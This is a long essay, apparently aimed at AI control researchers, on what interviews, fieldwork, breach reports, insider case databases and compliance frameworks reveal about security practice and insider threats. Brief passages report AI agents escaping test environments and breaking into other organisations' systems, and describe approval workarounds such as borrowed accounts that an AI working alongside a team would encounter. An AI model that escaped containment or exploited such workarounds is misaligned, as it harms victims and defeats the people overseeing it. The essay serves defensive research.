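As the IT commenter quoted earlier pointed out, one career gives a person a detailed view of only a few organisations. Kennedy (2025) interviewed 14 people who manage insider risk for *Managing insider risk 'entities' as the route to security convergence*, with a focus on the United Kingdom. His stated aim was to discover their tacit knowledge. They had 5 to 45 years of experience, in both government and business, and Kennedy found them by snowball sampling, in which participants put the researcher in touch with others.

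All 14 participants said that organisations generally do not manage insider risk effectively. All 14 also thought that a security team would probably not be the first to detect an insider, and participants thought that colleagues and line managers were better placed to see the early signs. Eleven complained that other departments do not work well with security. One participant said that HR often investigates or disciplines an employee without the security team hearing about it. Another said that monitoring software reports a problem too late, after somebody has sent the data out. Twelve wanted organisations to manage physical, computer and personnel security together, but one of the two who had doubts expected this to produce "just a bigger silo". All 14 thought that AI systems could also become insiders.

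Such agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because snowball sampling tends to find people who know each other and think alike. The participants also work in personnel security, and nine of them said that the field lacks education and training. They may be right, but people in most professions would say something similar. Kennedy recruited people who manage insider risk, so HR managers had little chance to answer the criticism of their departments.

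The participants' answers, as Kennedy reports them, are mostly opinions about what organisations in general get wrong, which general questions tend to produce. Some of those opinions are testable. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or a change in behaviour, before the arrest. This supports the view that colleagues notice important signs, though in most of the cases apparently nobody did.

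RAND, an American research organisation, had a more specific purpose than Kennedy did. Its researchers wanted to know how attackers might steal a model's weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training it, and what a company would need to do to stop them. They interviewed 32 experts:

- 8 senior information security staff at leading AI companies
- 6 other senior staff at those companies
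- 6 information security specialists from national security agencies
- 6 prominent information security experts from industry
- 4 independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI organisations
- 2 specialists in insider threats

The researchers collected 38 attack methods and asked the experts how feasible each would be for attackers of different strengths. They showed the experts provisional scores, asked for corrections, and then held workshops where the experts could argue with each other. The final scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and the researchers disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted.

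RAND also found a way for people with security clearances to contribute what they knew without describing secret cases. Even if there was no public evidence that anyone had used an attack method, RAND could include it when several experts testified that real cases existed. The weakness is that officials with the same contacts may all have heard about the same incident, and outsiders can't check this.

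Interviewing several experts also showed where they disagree. Their views varied little on ordinary hacking but widely on physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of employees as spies. They disagreed more about the strongest attackers than about weaker ones, but agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND recommends decoy files that reveal an intruder who opens them, but adds that many experts think decoys are ineffective, and a control researcher would learn more from that disagreement than from an average score.

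Some of the same researchers used a more structured process for a second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), about protecting the ideas behind AI systems. They recruited 20 experts, ten of whom came to a two-day workshop in San Francisco under the Chatham House rule. They sent out worksheets two weeks beforehand, so they had a record of what experts thought before the discussion could influence them. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, promised not to attribute anything to anyone, and deleted the recordings after checking the transcripts.

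Elicitation is a method of theft in which a spy draws information out of employees in conversation. A control researcher's request to talk through a recent case can look much the same to a security analyst. Bridges, Iannacone and colleagues (2018), in *How do information security workers use host data?*, interviewed 13 people from five security operations centres, usually for about an hour. In their experience, nobody seemed willing to take part unless someone at the organisation already trusted the research team. Interviewees are therefore likely to come from organisations that researchers already know.

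### How much a small sample misses

If 10% of organisations use a valuable practice, a researcher who interviews 14 people, as Kennedy did, may never hear of it. An interviewee will mention the practice only if their organisation uses it (probability *p*) and they recall it during the interview (probability *r*). The chance that any one interviewee mentions it is *pr*, so the chance that none of *n* interviewees does is (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

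The table gives the results for *p* = 0.1. The two lower recall rates are those of the surgeons with and without prompting.

| Chance that an interviewee who knows the practice recalls it | Chance that 14 interviews miss it | Interviews needed to cut that chance to 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 23% | 29 |
| 66% | 38% | 44 |
| 44% | 53% | 67 |

A researcher who raises recall from 44% to 66% by asking better questions needs about a third fewer interviews, which matters when each one requires an introduction and an hour of a busy person's time. But even with perfect recall, there is a 23% chance of missing the practice.

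This calculation assumes that each interviewee comes from a different organisation, chosen at random, and knows only that one. Snowball sampling makes this unlikely. If the 14 interviewees included two from each of seven organisations, the chance of missing the practice at 66% recall would rise from 38% to 52%. Long careers have the opposite effect, because someone who has had five employers can report on all of them.

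The recall rates also come from surgery, and the share of an operation's steps that a surgeon remembers is a poor guide to whether a security manager will mention a particular practice. Some managers will remember the practice but have signed an agreement not to discuss it. Like forgetting, confidentiality lowers *r*, but better prompts don't help with it.

RAND's sample was larger, but only two of its experts specialised in insider threats. At 66% recall, there is a 45% chance that neither of two interviewees would mention a practice that half of all organisations use. This overstates the problem, since some of the other 30 experts must also have known something about insiders, but a control researcher who repeated the exercise should still recruit more insider-threat specialists.

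A small set of interviews can reveal a practice but gives little idea of how common it is. If one of 14 interviewees mentions a practice, 2% of organisations might use it, or 20%. A survey can narrow this range. Bridges and colleagues describe an earlier study of outsourced system administrators that combined 20 interviews with a questionnaire that more than 200 people answered. However, researchers can only write survey questions about practices they already know of.

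### Working as an analyst

Researchers can rely less on practitioners' memories by watching them work or, better, doing the work themselves. Sundaramurthy and colleagues did this in security operations centres. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes the project as a three-and-a-half-year anthropological study at several sites. According to Bridges and colleagues, the fieldworkers shadowed analysts and also took on their jobs. The fieldworkers found conflicts built into the work. For instance, analysts wanted to keep learning about new threats but were under constant pressure to produce figures and reports to prove their worth to managers.

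The fieldworkers also introduced a tool that automated some repetitive tasks. A centre adopted it, but analysts quickly abandoned it when nobody updated it as their work changed. An interviewer who visited soon after the tool arrived might have reported a success.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues placed two doctoral students in the security operations centre of a multinational company for six months to build AI tools for its staff. Eighteen people took part, including the company's head of information security. Everyone worked remotely, so the students could not overhear conversations or drop by someone's desk, and learned instead by watching shared screens and joining video meetings. A supporter inside the company vouched for them and told them whom to approach. They followed a cycle based on the work of the management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka, in which they picked up tacit knowledge by taking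 part, tried to put it into words, built it into a tool, and then watched whether analysts made the tool part of their routine.

One tool was meant to write searches of the company's security records. The first version learned from examples on a supplier's website and one example the students wrote after investigating an alert themselves. Searches that did not draw on the students' example were worse, and analysts complained. The tool needed examples from the analysts' own work, but they were busy and slow to provide them until their director told them to. The analysts used the tool more after that.

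This suggests a good reason for researchers to build a tool from what they learn. If a researcher has misunderstood the job, the people who do it will find out when they try to use the tool, but they may never read a report containing the same mistake. This is only a partial test, since a tool can also fail because it lacks computing power or permission. At this company, rules about what an AI system could access kept another of the tools partly manual.

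*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the longest of the 2026 studies, reports on 14 months of fieldwork at a large American university. Two doctoral students trained as entry-level analysts and worked regular shifts. They built an AI assistant that gathered evidence about each alert and drafted a report. For the last four months, they offered it to experienced colleagues, and they compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts eventually filed on 108 alerts.

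The analysts used at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict only 67% of the time. The assistant was unsure about 40 alerts, and the analysts closed 26 of these as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were the same kind of alert, triggered when a computer on the network appeared to use a service that makes it reachable from the internet. This can look suspicious, but the analysts knew that university students run their own machines and routinely set up such connections. The assistant could not look this up anywhere.

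This knowledge had simply never been written down, and the disagreement exposed it without the researchers having to think of the right question or rely on anyone's memory. Control researchers could use the same method elsewhere by giving an AI system everything an organisation has written down about a task, letting it work on real cases, and asking the experts about each case where they disagree with it.

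Analysts also held the assistant to an unwritten standard of proof. In its first month, they used it on only three alerts. It reported the results of its checks accurately but in text, and analysts were used to attaching screenshots of the original source. One insisted on repeating every check by hand. After the students added screenshots, analysts used the assistant on 105 more alerts and kept at least some of the images 90% of the time. The researchers rightly treat the comparison as descriptive, because the earlier period had only three cases.

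All this comes from one centre, staffed mainly by students who worked 10 to 20 hours a week. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of the 108 alerts, and they chose which alerts to use the assistant on. They also saw its reasoning before they reached their own verdicts. Nobody investigated the closed alerts a second time, so the study can't show that the analysts were right to call them harmless. The fieldworkers had learned the job from the same team and may have shared its mistakes. Banstola and colleagues accept that studies of several sites allow more comparison, but argue that they give researchers less opportunity to check what people say against what they do.

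The setting also limits what AI control researchers can learn from this work. Analysts in a security operations centre spend most of their time on alerts that turn out to be harmless, many about threats from outside. None of these fieldworkers is known to have joined an insider threat team, which is the closest human equivalent to a team that monitors AI systems. Kelly says such teams can see all of an organisation's data feeds, so few employers would welcome a visiting doctoral student. An AI company could more easily place its own control researchers with its insider threat staff for a few months.

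Even inside the multinational company, Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues struggled to find written accounts of past incidents. Staff rarely wrote a formal report on what caused an incident unless the incident was severe or someone had escalated it. Researchers who want to know how security teams handle ordinary incidents will mostly have to ask them or watch them work.

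## What breach reports reveal and leave out

A breach report is a written account of a security failure, its causes and the response. Organisations write reports on some of their worst failures, and some of these become public. A report can include details that an interviewee might forget or prefer not to mention, such as the year a company stopped replacing its old keys. Its reliability depends on who wrote it and what the author stood to gain or lose by being candid.

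| Kind of report | Author | What candour can gain | What candour can cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Official inquiry | A panel that a government appoints | Influence over policy and a name for independence | The goodwill of companies that it cannot compel to help |
| Regulator's finding | An agency that enforces a law | A stronger case, and a warning to other companies | A defeat in court if the agency overstates its evidence |
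| Court record | The two sides and the judge | Each side gains by exposing the other's failings | Each side may hand its opponent evidence |
| Company post-mortem | The company that failed | Customers' trust | Lawsuits, fines and embarrassment |
| Aggregated statistics | Insurers, security companies or academics who pool cases | Publicity, at little risk to victims who stay anonymous | The supply of cases, if readers can identify a victim |

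One breach can produce several reports. The company's own account usually comes first, and the company has the strongest reasons to be cautious. Regulators and courts can demand documents, but they look for whatever bears on a legal claim, and a case that settles early may leave little on record. To protect victims, statistics omit the circumstances that would explain why a safeguard failed.

### Why investigators stop writing reports

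Many investigations never produce a written report. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 69 people who deal with the aftermath of breaches, mostly in the United States: 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people from insurance and 5 others, such as regulators and recruiters.

The first 29 interviews were about how cyber insurance affects investigations of breaches. The researchers drew 12 general statements from the answers and invited practitioners to contradict them in an open workshop on the streaming site Twitch, which had 61 viewers, 17 of whom commented. The researchers dropped one statement, that victims often replace their technical investigators partway through, after several commenters said this was rare. They also softened their view that insurers were lowering the quality of investigations, because a participant pointed out that firms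 save time in a crisis if they have already agreed on prices and worked together. They kept the other 11 statements, but most viewers wrote nothing, and the researchers accept that people can't contradict a statement they don't understand.

According to the surviving statements, a company that discovers a breach calls its insurer's hotline, and a lawyer from an outside firm usually answers. The lawyer recommends investigators from the insurer's approved list, often hires them on the company's behalf, and oversees their work. The insurer mostly hears the results by word of mouth. One law firm worked with 80% of the insurers the researchers examined.

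Economics did not explain why lawyers were so central, so the researchers carried out 40 more interviews, 23 of them with breach lawyers. The lawyers had indicated that they would not join a workshop, so the researchers checked their findings by emailing a written summary instead. Most of the lawyers discouraged investigators from writing formal reports or putting recommended fixes in writing, and preferred to pass on recommendations orally or in slides. One investigator estimated that lawyers request a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". One of the largest American cyber insurers sees a forensic report in fewer than 5% of its claims.

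*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) is a law article based on the same interviews. It reports that about half of the 23 lawyers routinely told investigators not to write a final report, and that none always encouraged one. When investigators did write a report, the lawyers edited it closely. One former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

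The lawyers were worried about lawsuits. In American courts, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, with two main exceptions. Attorney-client privilege protects communications with consultants whom a lawyer hires to help give legal advice. Work-product immunity protects material that people prepare because they expect litigation. A report that also helps a company repair its defences may not qualify for either.

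Court rulings on whether breach reports can stay confidential have been hard to predict. After hackers stole 41 million payment card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, the company ran two investigations, one of them purely for its lawyers, and a court kept that one confidential. The health insurer Premera hired a security firm before anyone discovered its breach, then told the firm to report to Premera's outside lawyers instead. The court refused to keep the resulting report confidential. But in 2021 a court kept IBM's report on the hotel chain Marriott confidential, even though IBM had worked for Marriott for years. *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2022) describes all three cases.

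Many lawyers pointed to a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One as the turning point. The court ordered the bank to hand over its breach report because the bank had commissioned it for business reasons. One lawyer obtained written reports about 75% of the time before the ruling and at most 25% of the time since. Recommendations worry lawyers even more than descriptions of what went wrong. If investigators recommend nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of a later breach can base a lawsuit on the other six.

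Some lawyers also thought little was lost, because investigators' recommendations were often generic or amounted to advertisements for their own services. Investigators replied that IT departments use written findings to get funding from management, and that lawyers garble technical advice when they relay it. Both professions have a stake in this dispute. Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers overstate the danger, since most breaches never lead to a lawsuit, and that emphasis on secrecy helps specialist law firms stay in charge. The study did not measure whether companies with written reports recovered faster or had fewer breaches later, and Woods and colleagues say the net effect of putting lawyers in charge is hard to judge.

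The lawyers also affect which incidents outsiders can learn about. Some were willing to commission a report when the company had strong defences or when nobody's personal data was stolen, but avoided one when the findings were bad. The written record therefore tends to omit the worst-run companies, where the lessons might be most useful.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose a new legal privilege for the response to a breach. It would apply whether or not a lawyer was involved, and a company would keep it after sharing its findings with insurers, regulators or business partners. Unlike earlier proposals, theirs would not cover security assessments made before a breach, because the interviews suggested that fear of lawsuits did little harm to those assessments. A second proposal would stop plaintiffs from using a company's repairs after a breach as evidence of negligence, as an American rule already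 does for repairs after accidents.

On their own, these protections would make it harder for customers to hold a careless company to account, so the article pairs them with a duty to disclose standardised facts about the breach. That duty is more valuable to control researchers than the protections are, because a privileged report might reach an insurer, but researchers would learn nothing from it unless the insurer published what it learned from many such reports.

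### What one official inquiry uncovered

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They had obtained a signing key, created by Microsoft in 2016, that let them forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's checks let it open government and company accounts too.

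The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is the official inquiry into the case. The Biden administration set up the Board, a panel of government officials and industry experts, to study major incidents. The review's footnotes are unusually helpful because they distinguish published information from what people told the Board in meetings or written answers. A footnote to a meeting does not prove that a fact was new to the public, but several of the facts sourced this way are ones that companies seldom volunteer.

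For example, Microsoft told the Board that it used to replace its consumer signing keys infrequently and by hand. It stopped in 2021, after the manual process was linked to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active, so a key it had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked two years later. Control researchers could learn a lot from this case, in which Microsoft suspended a safeguard because it had disrupted the service and had no system to remind anyone to restore it.

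The Board also learned that Microsoft's staff drew up 46 hypotheses about the cause, including one in which an insider stole the key while Microsoft was creating it, and assigned a team to each. The teams tried to prove how the theft happened, that it could no longer happen the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. Microsoft's insider threat investigation found no evidence of a malicious insider. The Board reports that result in one sentence and doesn't describe whom or what the investigators examined.

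The inquiry also exposed an error in Microsoft's post-mortem. In September 2023, Microsoft wrote in a blog post that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. In November, it told the Board that it had realised soon after publication that the post was inaccurate, because it had found no crash dump containing the key. It corrected the post in March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Anyone compiling a database of breaches that winter could have recorded a cause that Microsoft already knew it could not support.

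The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Journalists had already reported that an alert nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" detected the hackers. The Board added that analysts had designed such alerts after three years of dealing with unusual mailbox access, and that the alerts compared each application's behaviour with its normal pattern. The alerts relied on a detailed log that was available only with a more expensive licence. The Board heard that few organisations studied this log closely, so buying the licence would not have been enough to detect the intrusion.

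The Board also asked other large cloud companies how they protected their systems, and found that those companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. This shows that Microsoft could realistically have adopted the controls. It is weaker evidence that the controls would have stopped these hackers, who may never have tried as hard to get into the other companies.

Some important facts are missing from the report because Microsoft still did not know them, including how and when the hackers obtained the key. Readers cannot check the sources of other facts, since 29 of the first 100 footnotes consist only of the word "Anonymized". The report also leaves out the reasoning behind some decisions. It explains why Microsoft stopped replacing keys, but not whether anyone inside the company argued for starting again. It also does not explain why the analysts pursued the alert, even though it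 had produced false alarms before and the activity could have passed for normal this time. An interviewer using the critical decision method could ask the analysts what made them take it seriously.

### No standing board since January 2025

The Microsoft review was the third and last that the Board completed. In January 2025, the acting homeland security secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The dismissals ended the Board's investigation into how Salt Typhoon, a group with Chinese state backing, hacked nine American telecommunications companies. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the department had still announced no new Board members by November 2026.

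Even critics of the dismissals saw flaws in the old arrangement. The Board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it could review an incident only when a senior official asked it to. A Republican committee chairman complained that nothing held the Board's members accountable for conflicts of interest. In *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, Greene (2025) defended the Board as vital but thought the government could improve its original design.

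Without the Board, organisations mostly investigate themselves. Over six days in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency. Officials have not tied any of them to hackers. In a fairly candid preliminary post-mortem, Microsoft described a defect it had introduced in July and admitted that testing had missed it partly because the tests concentrated on weaker hardware. The National Security Agency issued only a brief statement. In *Quo iisti CSRB?*, Rosenzweig (2026) calls such explanations "self-serving", though perhaps accurate, and wants an independent body to check them.

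Members of Congress have proposed two successors. A bipartisan bill introduced in November 2026 would create a board inside CISA to investigate cyber and AI incidents. Another bill, from Senator Ed Markey, would create an independent board that could subpoena witnesses but would not assign legal blame. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

Markey's bill responds to incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Accounts of these incidents are the closest thing AI control has to breach reports about AI insiders. Johnson (2026) points out in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the companies that built the systems largely control what the public learns about the incidents. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government agency's statistics portal in June 2026,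 and OpenAI found out in August. The Australian prime minister said the company did not tell him until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox.

### How researchers collect insider cases

Researchers can look beyond a single report by pooling many cases. CERT, a cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has gathered insider cases since 2001 and has the best-known collection. The 2012 edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* drew on more than 700 cases, and the 2022 edition drew on more than 3,000.

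CERT's staff work largely from court documents and news reports, and have sometimes interviewed investigators, victims or convicted insiders. They code each case by recording the same kinds of information about the organisation, the insider and the incident, including how the insider carried it out and how someone noticed it. They also sort cases into types such as fraud, sabotage and theft of intellectual property. Coding lets researchers count features across hundreds of cases, but it can't recover what the original documents omit. If a court file mentions no earlier warning signs, there may have been none, or the prosecutor may not have needed to mention them.

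A 2012 study by CERT and the US Secret Service coded 80 frauds in the financial sector, 67 by insiders and 13 by outsiders. On average, the insiders had been stealing for about 32 months before their employers found out. A collection of detected frauds will therefore always miss some that are still under way, and it can never include insiders who stopped without being detected.

Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan wrote *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) mainly for people who guard nuclear material. It draws ten lessons from a close look at well-documented disasters, including the 1984 murder of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by two of her own bodyguards, rather than from a large set of coded cases. Each lesson warns against an assumption, such as that background checks will solve the problem, that staff follow the security rules, or that colleagues will recognise warning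 signs.

A few cases are enough to challenge an organisation's assumptions. One murder by bodyguards, for example, is good reason to doubt that the most carefully chosen staff could never turn on their employer. But disasters don't show how often background checks work, because an employer that turns away a would-be thief usually never learns that it prevented a theft. Bunn and Sagan observe that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, but nobody knows whether this is true of the other thefts.

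### Why failures cannot give a success rate

An insider's attempt reaches the public record only if it succeeds or comes close, someone detects it, and someone discloses it. Suppose a researcher finds 30 reports of insiders getting round a rule that two people must approve every sensitive command. Those reports alone don't show how well the rule works. In both of the following invented histories, the companies detect half of the successful attempts and disclose a fifth of the ones they detect.

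| | The rule works well | The rule works badly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts by insiders | 3,000 | 375 |
| Attempts that the rule stops | 2,700 (90%) | 75 (20%) |
| Attempts that succeed | 300 | 300 |
| Successes that companies detect | 150 | 150 |
| Successes that companies disclose | 30 | 30 |

The researcher sees only the bottom row, which is the same in both histories. More reports of the same kind would not help tell them apart, because those reports would also leave out the number of attempts.

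Comparing breach reports from companies with and without a safeguard can even make a useful safeguard look harmful. Suppose two similar groups of companies each face 100 breach attempts, and only the first group monitors its staff. Monitoring stops 40 of the attempts and helps the companies detect 45 of the 60 that succeed. In the second group, all 100 attempts succeed, but the companies detect only 20. If both groups disclose a fifth of what they detect, the monitored companies produce nine breach reports and the others produce four, even though the monitored companies had 40 fewer breaches.

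People had noticed warning signs in almost 40% of the convictions that RAND cited, but a database of convicted insiders also leaves out the innocent people who showed the same signs. Suppose that a company has 10,000 employees, five of whom are malicious, and that two of those five behave worryingly. If 5% of the innocent employees behave the same way for other reasons, the company has about 500 innocent people to investigate along with the two malicious ones.

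To estimate how well a safeguard works, a researcher needs to compare organisations that had it with organisations that faced similar threats without it, and to be equally likely to learn about breaches in both groups. One practical design is a case-control study, which medical researchers use for rare diseases. The researcher takes companies that disclosed an insider breach, finds companies of similar size and business that had no known breach in the same period, and checks which companies in each group had the safeguard at the time.

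Suppose that 20 of 50 breached companies had the two-person rule, compared with 35 of 50 unbreached ones. The odds of having the rule are 20 to 30 in the first group and 35 to 15 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 0.29. Since breaches are rare, companies with the rule disclosed breaches at a little under a third of the rate of companies without it. The companies with the rule may also have had other good defences, and some of the "unbreached" companies may simply have detected nothing. If a safeguard also improves detection, this comparison would understate its effectiveness.

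Insurers are well placed to run such a study, because they insure companies that make claims and many more that don't. They would need to know which security controls each company actually had in place and which failed, but lawyers advise against writing the reports that could document the failures. Records of failed attempts would supply another part of the missing count. Markey's proposed board would investigate near misses, in which someone narrowly averted an unauthorised attack by an AI agent, but it would hear only about attempts that somebody noticed.

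## What compliance frameworks record

Governments and industries often respond to security failures by writing rules to prevent more of them. A compliance framework is a published list of safeguards, called security controls, that an organisation must have in place or tells customers and regulators it has. One of the best-known American lists is SP 800-53, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. NIST published the current edition, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, in 2020 and amended it slightly in August 2025.

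Organisations have reasons besides security to follow a framework, so a company may adopt a security control that its own security staff think is useless. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) describes a $10 million fine that the body overseeing North America's power grid imposed on Duke Energy for 127 violations. Another organisation in the paper had assigned a tenth of its workforce solely to compliance. *NIST's Software Un-Standards* (Choi, 2025) explains that a 2018 Ohio law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they have adopted suitable security controls, such as those in another NIST framework.

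### From the Manning leaks to a minimum standard

The American government's insider threat rules followed a single famous failure, in which Chelsea Manning copied more than 280,000 classified files without setting off an alert, according to a security company executive quoted in SecurityWeek's *White House Issues National Insider Threat Policy*. In October 2011, President Obama signed Executive Order 13587, which required every agency with a classified network to set up a programme to detect and prevent insider threats. The order also created a task force of officials from the intelligence agencies, the FBI and several departments to write minimum standards within a year. The White House issued the standards in November 2012.

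The order and the standards both appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011). One stated aim of the policy was "institutionalizing executive branch best practices", so the task force was partly writing down what some agencies already did. This fits Kelly's recollection that agencies had been running their insider threat teams to differing standards. Under the new rules, each agency had to:

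- put a senior official in charge
- combine records from its security, counterintelligence, computer and HR staff
- monitor what people did on classified networks
- train employees with clearances within 30 days of their starting work, and every year after that

At first the White House released only a covering memo. Darien Kindlund, a scientist at the security company FireEye, told SecurityWeek that the memo did not explain how agencies should obtain the threat information they had to analyse. He added that organisations have far fewer insider incidents to learn from than malware attacks. The standards are now public and partly address his first point by listing the records that an insider threat team should be able to see, from travel reports to printer logs. They do not explain how to interpret those records, and they require agencies to look for "activity indicative of insider threat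 behavior" without giving examples.

The task force later went back to practitioners, holding working groups in late 2017 and focus groups in spring 2018. It used these to write a second document, the Maturity Framework, for agencies that wanted to go beyond the minimum. Agencies could choose the parts that suited them, because the task force had concluded from its inspections that further binding standards would be "a one-size-fits-some solution". Many agencies were still working to meet the 2012 standards in full, so the published minimum was a poor description of what they did.

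Insider threat practice also entered more general rules. In *Information on Pending Insider-Threat Program Requirements for Industry*, DCSA told defence contractors to expect similar obligations. CERT's insider threat team drafted recommended changes and additions to SP 800-53, according to a Software Engineering Institute podcast. SP 800-53 now has a control for insider threat programmes. myctrl.tools' *PM-12 Insider Threat Program* reproduces NIST's advice that the standards for classified settings can work well elsewhere. ODNI's *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019) connects the government's insider threat rules to individual controls in SP 800-53. A reader can trace a requirement back through these documents, but they rarely describe the incident that prompted it or the alternatives tried first.

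### One security control at four levels

Separation of duties means dividing a sensitive task so that no one person can complete it alone. It is a useful test of what a framework contains because the idea is simple and nearly everything that makes it work is specific to each organization.

NIST SP 800-53 lists separation of duties as AC-5. An organisation must identify and document which individuals' duties need separating, then set people's access to match. NIST leaves the list of duties blank for each organisation to fill in. Its commentary gives a few pointers, such as that the staff who administer access should not also administer the audit functions that could expose them. Leaving the list blank is sensible, since a bank and a power station have different tasks to divide, but an organisation could satisfy the wording by separating two trivial duties.

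Organisations also decide which systems the rule applies to. The U.S. Department of Education's *Access Control Standards* (2025) extends it to low-impact systems, while Tarleton State University in Texas requires it only for high-impact ones.

**The auditor's evidence.** NIST publishes a companion guide that assessors use to verify that security controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes (NIST, 2022). Assessors can examine documents, interview staff and test systems, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5*. For AC-5, they check, among other things, that the duties requiring separation "are defined" (quoted in ATO Pathways' *AC-5*). Companies that sell cloud services to the federal government can also attach a matrix of separated duties to their security plan, but don't have to, according to Cloudaware's *AC-5 Separation of Duties (M)(H)*.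 A matrix can prove that nobody officially holds two conflicting roles, but it can't show whether the second person reads a request before approving it. Anyone can look up what assessors check, though the completed matrices and the assessors' notes normally stay private.

**How a team carries it out.** Few organisations publish anything at this level. Tarleton State University's *AC-5* is an exception. It requires whoever is responsible for a system to keep a list of the people with administrative or special access, and to review it "on a regular basis". For anything further, the university refers staff to "any applicable internal procedures". A control researcher would want to read those procedures, if they exist, because they might specify whether an employee can approve a manager's request, how long an approver should spend on it, and who steps in when the usual approver is on holiday.

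Compliance frameworks officially allow some exceptions to their security controls. Tarleton's staff must remove or disable development tools on live systems when the tools "are not required", so a team can presumably keep them by deciding that it needs them. The power grid's rules require users to prove their identity "where technically feasible", so old equipment that can't check identity can stay in service. Government bodies that break the tax authority's data rules can apply for a six-month waiver, and nothing in the text prevents them from renewing it indefinitely.

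Unofficial exceptions are harder to find. During an outage, an engineer might borrow a colleague's account to approve an urgent repair, and the team might do it again at the next outage because it worked. No framework would record this, and an auditor who visits once a year is unlikely to see it. An AI system working alongside that team would face the approval process as the team practises it, including the use of borrowed accounts.

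### Security problems in a fully compliant organisation

Stevens and colleagues asked what could still go wrong if an organisation did everything a standard required and nothing more. They chose three American standards, covering federal tax information, payment cards, and the computer systems that run the power grid. Six researchers first read the tax standard separately, line by line, and noted the exact wording of anything that might create a security problem. Their separate findings matched closely, scoring 0.815 on a measure that allows for chance agreement, where 1 is a perfect match. The group kept an issue only if everyone agreed on it. They then split into smaller groups for the other two standards.

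The researchers found 148 issues. They showed 49 of these to four experts who worked with the standards: two from New York City's cybersecurity agency, one from an organisation on the payment card industry's standards council, and one who had helped write the power grid rules. An expert could confirm an issue from experience, call it plausible elsewhere, or reject it.

| Standard | Security controls | Issues found | Checked by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
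| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts confirmed 36 of the 49 issues they reviewed, but the rate varied widely between standards. The power grid expert confirmed only one of nine. He explained that other documents in the same family of rules fill many of the gaps, and the researchers had deliberately read each standard on its own. He had also helped to write the rules, which may have made him more lenient. The experts saw a disproportionate share of the most serious issues, so the overall rate may not hold for the other 99. Still, the experts' jobs depend on these standards, so they had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

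Many of the issues were gaps in procedures. The tax data standard did not require technicians to check a backup before restoring it after a breach, so they could reinstall the attacker's way in. The payment card standard set no deadline for fixing weaknesses found in a test attack. Power companies had to keep only 90 days of logs, although some intruders stay hidden for years. All three standards had weak rules for reviewing and removing users' access, which is a basic defence against insiders.

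The tax standard limited people's access to what they "need to know" but had no equivalent limit for machines. This low-risk issue looks more important now than it did then. The New York experts thought the problem was plausible elsewhere but weren't sure their own agency had ever had it, because its data scientists already restricted the access of systems and automated accounts.

The rejected issues are just as useful to someone looking for undocumented knowledge. The researchers thought the tax standard's rules on background checks could miss misconduct at a previous job. The New York agency replied that it was standard practice to gather records from the places where a person had lived or worked. It also encrypted whole tax records, which covered another gap. Experts who knew the job treated both practices as normal, but the standard required neither, so an outsider could not have learned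 about them from the text. In a follow-up, *Above and Beyond*, Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022) studied how organisations add their own measures where they think the rules fall short.

NIST officials told the researchers that nobody should use such standards as checklists, yet all four experts had seen auditors go through them line by line. Audits also affect when people do security work. The New York agency's compliance team spent about four months preparing for its most recent audit. A payment card assessor said companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to finish them in the 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Auditors certified Target as compliant in September 2013, two months before a huge theft of its customers' card numbers.

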